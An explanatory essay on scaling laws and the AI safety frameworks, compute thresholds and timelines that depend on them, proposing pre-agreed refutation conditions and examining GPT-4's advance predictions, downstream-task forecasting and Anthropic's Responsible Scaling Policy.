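# Stating in advance what would refute a scaling-based AI safety plan

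## Scaling laws, the plans that rest on them, and what a refutation condition contains

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Since 2020 such formulas have described language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with some precision. Developers now use them to decide how often to test for dangerous abilities, legislators to choose the size of model a law should cover, and forecasters to estimate the year in which AI will be able to do a particular kind of work.

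Each of these uses assumes a *scaling regularity*, meaning a stable numerical relation between AI performance and computing power, data or calendar time. A *scaling-based plan* is a safety framework, legal threshold or timeline that works only if some scaling regularity continues, which it may not. A *refutation condition* is an observation that the plan's authors agree in advance would lead them to revise the plan. Agreeing in advance matters because people who have invested in a plan can explain away almost any surprise after it happens, but they find that harder if they have already written down what would count against the plan.

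### Compute, loss and the formula

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. A rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

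*Pretraining loss* is a model's average error in predicting text before any later training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over text that the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of a guess among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the two as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Neither covers everything that makes a finished model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities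 for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

The scaling law connects the two quantities:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that compute, split sensibly between model size and data. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because language is not perfectly predictable. The positive constant A sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and the exponent a sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows.

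With E = 1.82, A = 2,700 and a = 0.178, rounded values that fit a well-known set of models, the predicted loss is 2.04 at 10^23 FLOP, 1.96 at 10^24 FLOP and 1.92 at 10^25 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, E. The absolute gains shrink, from 0.07 to 0.05, but a small drop near the floor may still greatly change what a model can do.

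### Where the formula came from, and how it has already changed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula for compute set no lower limit on the loss, so it had to fail at some point. They estimated that at around 10^4 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the loss predicted by their compute law would fall below what their data law allowed. They put the loss at that point at about 1.7 nats per token and warned that their numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper thus contains half of a refutation condition, since it gives an assumption, a quantity and the point at which the assumption must break. It lacks a commitment by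 anyone to act on the result, because it is a research paper.

Two years later a team at DeepMind revised the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a loss with a floor and two further terms:

L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^α + A₂/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training. Setting C = 6ND and choosing the N and D that minimize loss for each C gives the one-variable formula above, with a = αβ/(α + β).

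The practical disagreement was over how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Part of the earlier result came from Kaplan and colleagues' use of one fixed schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) in all their runs, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to. The new results overturned the advice that developers had drawn from the broad regularity, but not the regularity itself.

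The DeepMind recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, is not universal either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models far past that ratio on purpose, because small models cost less to run. Two models with equal training compute can therefore have different losses.

The numbers in the formula also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the DeepMind data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit, the source of the rounded values above, moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. They also found that the reported uncertainty was far too small. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer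 than 500. These errors make it harder to tell when a forecast has failed. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of the experiments, the old and new fits agree to within about 0.01. Extended to 10^25 FLOP, they differ by about 0.07, which is more than the drop in loss that either fit predicts from the last tenfold increase in compute. A result halfway between them would be surprising under either fit, but it would show only that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

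Theory so far offers limited support for extrapolating scaling laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026) states that no existing theory predicted the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural language. The paper proposes a theory that does so when data is the limiting factor, and its predictions matched experiments on two small collections of text. For the largest models, the main reason to trust extrapolation is still that it has worked before.

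### From compute to danger in four links

A low loss harms nobody. To get from the formula to a decision about safety, a plan needs some or all of a chain of four links:

1. Compute predicts loss.
2. Loss predicts task performance.
3. Task performance indicates danger.
4. The trend over time says when.

The link from compute to loss is the best supported. The link from loss to task performance is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably.

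How well task performance indicates danger depends on whether the test resembles the harm people worry about, and on whether anyone thought to test the right kind of model. Some dangerous systems fall outside the chain altogether. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised models like this can need so little compute that no general formula for language models would flag them.

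Linking scaling laws to dates requires combining several trends. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, while better algorithms added the equivalent of another doubling every nine months. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models with equal values should be equally capable.

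Different plans depend on different links in this chain. A safety framework, such as those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish for their own models, typically sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Since the developer tests its models directly, it does not need a scaling law to notice an ability that is already there. But its tests are worthless unless task performance indicates danger. It also needs the other links to decide how much a model may grow between rounds of tests, and how early to start building safeguards that take a year or more to finish.

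A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement places duties on a developer. It relies most heavily on the chain, because a regulator who knows only the compute must trust that compute predicts loss, that loss predicts task performance and that task performance indicates danger. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. At the rate of algorithmic improvement just given, the same FLOP count will achieve after three years what would take 16 times as much compute today. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that efforts to regulate frontier AI largely assume that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more advanced abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accordingly recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the threshold.

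A timeline needs the trend over time and may need little else. A forecaster who plots test scores against release dates and extends the line makes no claim about compute. A forecaster who starts from the expected supply of chips also needs the links from compute to loss and from loss to task performance. Predicting when a danger will arise, rather than when a score will be reached, also requires the link from task performance to danger.

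### The six parts of a refutation condition

The idea has a forerunner in military planning. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method for finding the assumptions in a finished plan that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to events. For each of these, the planners set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that somebody must act. In one case close to the present subject, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company in late 2000 that its plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The planner seemed taken aback, then agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so.

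A continuing trend makes an easy assumption to overlook, since it looks like a description of the world and not like a bet. Some outside assessors now look for such bets: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks partly on whether they spell out the assumptions they depend on. But a stated assumption is only the start. For a plan that rests on a numerical trend, a signpost also needs a forecast to compare the world with and a consequence that the authors have accepted beforehand. A complete refutation condition has six parts:

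- the assumption;
- the measured quantity;
- the forecast, with its range;
- the size and duration of deviation that counts;
- the revision that follows;
- who decides.

Suppose a developer's best model scores 150 on a *capability index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score so that models can be compared over time. The developer believes that a model scoring 170 could seriously help an attacker, and that the developer's current computer security would not stop a thief from copying such a model. Better security will take 18 months to build. Scores have been rising by ten points a year, so the developer expects to reach 170 in two years. The table compares a refutation condition for this plan with a more familiar kind of promise: "We will review our assumptions regularly and update our approach as needed."

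| Part | Invented condition | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The index rises steadily, so no model reaches 170 before the new security is ready | "Our assumptions", unnamed |
| Measured quantity | Index score of the developer's best model, released or not, every three months | None |
| Forecast and range | Ten points a year; 80% range of seven to thirteen | None |
| Deviation that counts | Above the range in two tests in a row | None |
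| Revision | No larger training run until the security is ready; new dates for all later safeguards | "As needed" |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator declares the condition met; the board must order the revision within 30 days | "We" |

The upper end of the range depends on when the security will be ready. At thirteen points a year, the model reaches 170 after about eighteen and a half months, just after the security is ready. At fourteen, it reaches 170 after about seventeen months, before the security is ready, so the plan fails even though a forecaster might call fourteen a near miss.

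A longer duration requirement reduces false alarms but delays the response. Even if the forecast is sound, one test in ten will land above an 80% range, so a rule that acted on any single high score would give nearly one false alarm, on average, over the two years. But waiting for confirmation uses up *lead time*, the time needed to put a response in place after a warning. Suppose that progress runs at twice the expected rate. Two high scores in a row would trigger the condition in month six, six months before the model reaches 170. A rule requiring four in a row would trigger in month twelve, when the model has already reached 170.

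Of the six parts, planners will be most tempted to leave the revision open, reasonably, because nobody knows what the surprise will look like. But a revision written afterwards is hard for outsiders to judge. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed, and found the record of material changes hard to follow. A reader of such a record may be unable to tell whether a developer changed its plan because a forecast failed or because the old commitment had become inconvenient. Planners can still replace a revision agreed beforehand if it turns out to be wrong, but they have to do so openly.

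### Three ways for a forecast to fail

*Progress faster than forecast* chiefly threatens safety frameworks, because safeguards take time to build. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports a recent case in the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone whose preparations depended on the earlier rate now has a failed forecast.

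If loss starts to fall faster per year, the scaling law linking compute to loss may still hold, because loss also falls faster when a company increases its compute faster. If the condition says only "if scaling breaks", people could argue for months about whether it had been met, so the assumption has to name one regularity, with its units.

*Progress slower than forecast* is mainly a problem for timelines and for decisions based on them. If a dangerous model arrives later than expected, a safety framework prepared for it has cost money but has protected everyone in the meantime. A timeline that predicted the model for this year is wrong, and a government that passed emergency measures because of it will find it harder to persuade people of the next warning. Apparent slowdowns also tempt people to revise too soon. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than its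 predecessor GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the headlines that followed, declaring scaling dead. The research group Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had put its effort into the later stages of training, which were easier to expand quickly on a smaller model. Six months after the release, OpenAI's loss began the steep fall just described. A condition that required a slowdown to last, say, a year would have kept forecasters from revising a timeline because of one model.

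For a regulator, the GPT-5 episode shows that a compute threshold can stop tracking ability, since compute went down while ability went up. Such a threshold uses compute as a *proxy*, a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure the one that matters. Loss can also become a less reliable proxy. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the leading edge of open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He is unsure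 whether the figure carries over to the closed models of the leading companies.

This failure threatens compute thresholds most, and it is the hardest to notice. Compute can grow exactly as forecast, and loss can follow the formula closely, while models below the threshold become as dangerous as those above it were when legislators set it. Measuring the proxy will not reveal this, so a refutation condition for a compute threshold needs a second measured quantity, such as the test results of models below the threshold. Safety frameworks are also exposed, though less directly, because a test of dangerous ability is itself a proxy for danger.

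### Crossing a threshold is not refuting a plan

Safety frameworks contain many statements of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". Each prescribes the developer's response to an expected event, a model crossing a capability threshold. A refutation condition looks similar, but meeting it means that the plan's forecast has failed and the developer has to change the plan.

In the invented example, a model that scores 170 in month 23 crosses the capability threshold but does not meet the refutation condition. The security has been ready for five months, and the developer applies it. A model that scores 170 in month 12 crosses the threshold and also meets the condition. The developer must protect that model as best it can and stop trusting the schedule for every later safeguard, since the same forecast produced them all. A score of 160 in month 6 crosses no threshold, and no existing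 model is dangerous, but if the previous test was also above the range, the condition is met and the revision is due. This last case is the most valuable to catch because the developer still has time to act, but a framework made up only of capability thresholds will miss it.

The same holds for laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its provider. The Act was designed for models above this threshold, so training one wouldn't refute the assumption behind it. A model below the threshold, trained with a tenth of the compute, would refute that assumption if it had the abilities the legislators were worried about.

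## OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, and announced that it had predicted part of the model's performance before training finished. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early case of a developer recording scaling predictions and then checking them. The motive was mainly practical, because a training run of that size costs too much to repeat with different settings. The engineers tuned small models instead and needed to know that the results would carry over. OpenAI also cited safety, saying that knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about how to make it safe and whether to release it.

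### Two forecasts and a surprise

One forecast was of GPT-4's final pretraining loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a scaling law in which loss falls toward a floor as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute without using any partial results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

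A loss on code tells most people nothing about what a model can do, so OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems. Here the measured quantity was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce working code. The formula was:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is taken over a set of problems. If a model's typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) is 10%, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the left-hand side by a third, then three such increases raise the pass rate to 22%, then 36%, then 51%. The ability seems to rise sharply on a chart of pass rates, although the left-hand side shrinks by the same proportion each time.

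The small models used for this forecast were trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to chart, was very accurate. Most of the other predictions were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

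OpenAI did not report the size of that miss or explain it. The formula may be the cause, because it has no ceiling below 100%. If large models keep making a few careless errors, the gap between forecast and result will be clearest on problems they nearly always solve.

For safety, the 15 problems left out matter more than the missed prediction. A pass rate that is too low to observe can't be estimated, so the method works only on problems that every model in the series solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It can therefore forecast the growth of an ability only if small models already have it faintly, whereas safety planners would most like early warning of abilities that small models lack altogether.

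The surprise was hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of whether it won. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had become worse at it with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline, and OpenAI cited the task as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict.

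The exercise supplies about half of what a refutation condition needs. OpenAI had an assumption (performance follows a power law from small models to large ones), measured quantities and forecasts. It published no range around the forecasts and no rule for what would count as a miss, and it did not commit to any action if GPT-4 performed very differently from the forecasts. Outsiders learned of the predictions only together with the results, and they could not redo the calculation because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training compute.

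### What became of the "common goal"

OpenAI planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped that this would become "a common goal in the field". It has not become common practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have publicly registered any such predictions since. Pachocki published loss figures in November 2026, but these are measurements of models that OpenAI had already trained.

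The closest successor came from Marin, an open project that publishes its models, data and training recipes. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Its training took 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Before training began, the team recorded a predicted loss of 2.252 (not comparable with losses on other texts), and about a month later the finished model achieved a lower one. That is good news for engineers, but for a safety plan, a model turning out better than its makers predicted is the kind of error that matters most.

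Marin has also released a series of models called Delphi. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the series' documentation, the release includes the training recipe and the data behind every chart, so a sceptic can refit the curves, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-4. To forecast benchmark scores, the Delphi team first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and then converts it into a score. Most of the problems arise in the conversion.

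### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how multiple-choice scores are calculated from a model's probabilities. They used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results tracked training compute at each step of the calculation from probability to score.

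On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Counting only the answers on offer, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options, it will get the question right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, and wrong if more than 0.4 is on one wrong option. A larger model can therefore do worse while its loss improves. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 0.30 and no other option more than 0.25, while a larger one gives the right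 answer 0.40 and one wrong answer 0.50. The larger model has the lower loss on this question, but only the small model gets it right.

Unlike ordinary noise, these shifts don't cancel out when researchers average over many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer on every question, but those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer. They show that a score can be unpredictable even when everything it is calculated from changes smoothly, though they don't dispute the scaling law for loss or the possibility of better tests.

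The problem extends beyond this one mechanism. Lourie and colleagues found that 28 of 46 tasks did not improve predictably. As loss fell, performance got worse on some of these tasks and rose and then fell on others, while the rest were noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Apparently harmless choices also changed the results. When the researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on program code, the order reversed.

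Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that used some of the same tasks. One test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in the other. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in the second study, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This matters for writing refutation conditions because a missing trend may be a fault of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better methods may make forecasts reliable.

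In December 2025 a team at Apple replied that the forecasters had been taking a detour. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI had used for HumanEval. The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. To test the formula's predictions, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and compared its forecasts with the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

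The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7 because errors in the first step grew in the second. A good fit to the small models also did not guarantee accurate extrapolation, since on ARC-Challenge a two-step curve fitted them better than one of the direct formulas did but extrapolated worse.

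This contradicts Lourie and colleagues less than it appears to. Krajewski and colleagues kept one training recipe, used a single data mixture for their main results, chose popular benchmarks and excluded results within five points of chance from their curve fits. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature and calls its results mixed, cites a related finding that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size and design, as long as the training data stays the same. A developer forecasting its own next model can try to meet such conditions. A regulator who knows only how much compute a company used does not know whether the company met them, and is closer to the situation Lourie and colleagues describe.

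Even for the developer, a factor of 6.7 is not much, because it covers only about fifteen months of growth if training compute increases four- to fivefold a year, as it did until 2024. OpenAI's factor of a thousand was far more ambitious, but the company tested it on one model and one benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues also acknowledge that they provide no calibrated ranges, so a planner cannot yet use their formula to decide how large a miss should count. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network needs data from the early part of a run to forecast the rest, so any warning would come after training had started.

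### Reinforcement learning and Ord's estimates

All these forecasts cover only pretraining. This mattered little in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and hardly changed with later training based on human feedback. Later training matters more for reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, which also takes more *inference compute*, the computing power used to run a trained model.

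In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, used charts released by OpenAI to estimate how performance grows with inference compute and with reinforcement-learning compute. The charts showed scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from roughly one third to two thirds. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 was consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

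Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had taken about a hundred times more pretraining compute. According to two published estimates, an equal gain from inference takes a thousand times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, it would have to grow a millionfold to match one such step.

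The early increases in reinforcement-learning compute added little to the total because they started from such a small base. In Ord's illustrative figures, going from o1 to o3 multiplied reinforcement-learning compute by ten but raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once the two stages use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning was close to its effective limit. Since he believed that pretraining scaling had already stalled, he expected most further gains from compute to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model. He thought this lengthened timelines.

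The estimates rest on limited data. The o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axis, AIME is a single benchmark, and one of the two estimates behind the conversion came from a study of board games. Readers mostly disputed the premise about pretraining. One argued that GPT-4.5, which Ord counted as a disappointment, had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of software repair. Ord replied that benchmarks go in and out of use and that the jump had impressed people less than earlier ones, but agreed that this evidence was subjective. Another objected that GPT-4.5 was perhaps a threefold increase over recent models, which is weak evidence about the further hundredfold increase that companies planned by 2030. A third thought that pretraining had only paused and that reinforcement learning was the one-off boost.

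The third reader was closest. Four months after Ord's essay, OpenAI's pretraining loss began the steep fall that Cotra and Denain describe. Raschka (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026) took the company's figures as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not levelled off. Forecasters who had lengthened their timelines because of the supposed stall should therefore have shortened them again.

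The loss figures describe models before reinforcement learning. For that stage, Ord's estimate implies a gain of about 15 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in compute, in the middle of the score range. A developer could already register and test a forecast of this form, but outsiders can't, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

### Can anything refute the scaling hypothesis?

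Public argument is usually about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that cognitive ability grows with compute, which is vaguer than a prediction about a pass rate. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide it into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law in compute. They consider this falsifiable, since the error either fits such a curve or does not. They also find it uninteresting, because nobody would care about the curve if lower error had no connection with ability.

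In the strong version, new abilities emerge as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin adopt a definition on which an emergent ability appears both suddenly and unpredictably. The unpredictability makes refutation impossible, because no result can count against proponents if they won't say which abilities will appear or when. The suddenness may also be an illusion. In an earlier study, the apparent emergence of arithmetic skills disappeared when all-or-nothing marking was replaced with a measure that gave partial credit.

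OpenAI's loss forecast supports their verdict on the weak version, because the forecast could have failed and didn't. But refuting that version takes more care than they suggest. Their example of a refutation is a loss that stops falling, the "flattening" that sceptics expect. A loss curve with a floor flattens even when it follows a known power law. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short online note, rightly argues that the phrase should mean returns worse than the known power laws predict. Without a numerical forecast to compare it with, a flattening curve isn't evidence for or against the weak version.

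The strong version of the hypothesis is flawed because it fits both the falling scores on hindsight neglect and GPT-4's reversal of that trend. A believer could say that the ability had not yet emerged while scores were falling, and that it had emerged once GPT-4 did better. The 28 irregular tasks in the study by Lourie and colleagues don't count against the hypothesis either, since it never ruled out irregularity.

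The HumanEval forecast fits neither version. It gave a pass rate on a useful ability for a stated amount of compute, and it was wrong for one group of problems. So claims about abilities can be refuted if they are exact. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for exact claims, and recommend that AI researchers adopt preregistration, the social science practice of recording hypotheses and methods before an experiment. They also warn that journalists have reported IQ scores for language models, although nobody has shown that an IQ test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. A developer could predict such a score exactly and still learn little about what its model can do.

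Abilities that no small model shows are still hard to predict, but a safety plan does not have to predict when a dangerous ability will emerge. It can predict that the ability will be absent below some amount of training compute, for instance that no model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A single model below that limit that can do so refutes the claim, even if the ability emerged unpredictably.

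### An attempt to rank the evidence

After press reports that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had brought disappointing gains, Leon Lang complained on an internet forum that people who said "scaling breaks down" could mean any of six very different things. The replies included a call for equal precision from people who say scaling works. A commenter also ranked the six by how strongly each would count against scaling and noted what some of them would change.

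| What "scaling breaks down" might mean | Commenter's verdict | What the commenter would revise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss, after subtracting the floor, leaves its straight line on a logarithmic chart | Weakest evidence | Not stated |
| 2. Loss stays on the line, but task performance does not improve | Stronger | Not stated |
| 3. Task performance improves, but too slowly to justify the cost | Strongest short of refutation | Not stated |
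| 4. One of the above, even with better data | Refutation | More weight on better algorithms |
| 5. Pretrained, reasoning and agentic models all gain nothing reasonable from scaling up | Refutation | Less faith in better algorithms |
| 6. Nothing that companies can scale within two to three years succeeds enough to justify clusters costing about $100 billion | Refutation | Much longer timelines, unless governments pay |

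This is unusually close to a refutation condition for an informal reply, because it ties revisions to observations. The order of the observations is debatable. The commenter defined the scaling thesis as the claim that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work. The second observation contradicts that claim, but the third is compatible with it, because the claim doesn't specify how fast AI must improve. The sixth depends partly on investors. Models could improve exactly as forecast without anyone choosing to spend $100 billion on them, and a timeline would then have to change even though no scaling law had failed.

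Only the first observation would directly contradict a scaling law for loss, and even then the bend in the line has several possible explanations. One participant in another discussion on the same page remarked that a bend often just means somebody chose a training setting badly. Spoiling scaling by accident is much easier than improving on it, so a bend towards better performance is more interesting than one towards worse.

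Another participant suggested that the floor had been wrongly estimated. The two published estimates of the floor for the Chinchilla data, 1.69 and 1.82, illustrate the effect. Suppose the true floor is 1.82 and loss follows the law perfectly. Each hundredfold increase in compute then cuts the gap between the loss and the floor to 44% of its previous size. An analyst who subtracts 1.69 instead will see the gap shrink to 56% of its previous size between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, to 65% over the next hundredfold increase and to 76% over the one after that. Scaling appears to be breaking down on the analyst's chart, even though loss is still following the law.

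One person in the thread observed that many people at the companies that train the models must already know whether the curves bend. People outside still cannot check, because the figures OpenAI released in November 2026 give loss by date, not by compute.

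## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, committed the company to testing its models on a fixed schedule and to pausing if they became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a framework. The policy contained no public forecasts, whereas OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's results six months earlier but tied no decision to them. Anthropic has since issued nine versions, the latest (3.4) in July 2026. The early versions relied on smooth scaling and used compute to decide how often to test. The later ones no longer use compute to decide this, but they include a numerical test of whether progress has sped up.

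### A test after every fourfold rise

The policy sorts models by AI Safety Level, a scale based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic would pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

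Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for next-level abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which it estimated from measures such as a model's loss, even if that point came in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from later training and better tools. The tests were meant to give warning while effective compute still had to rise another sixfold before the real danger began.

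Suppose the tests start to give a warning at 100 units of effective compute and the danger starts at 600. A model tested at 99 units gives no warning. The next test, at 396 units, gives one, and effective compute can grow by another half while the testers work. If the danger started at 300 units instead, the model would already be dangerous by the test at 396. The schedule therefore depended on the assumption that no dangerous ability would go from undetectable to fully developed within a sixfold rise in effective compute.

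Anthropic planned for the possibility that it was wrong about this. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would lock down its parameters and consider deleting them. After a post-mortem, it would promptly update the policy, for instance by testing more often. This comes close to a refutation condition, since it specifies an observation and the revision that follows, but the observation is the accident that the schedule was supposed to prevent. A milder sign would be a model that showed nothing at one test and scored far above the warning level at the next. Fourfold steps would then be too coarse even if the model was still safe, but the policy did not call for more frequent tests in that case.

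According to the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), a review of the first year found that the tests in one domain had not aimed to establish the sixfold margin, because the company's methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later. This reasoning relied on smooth improvement, although the margin was meant to guard against improvement ceasing to be smooth.

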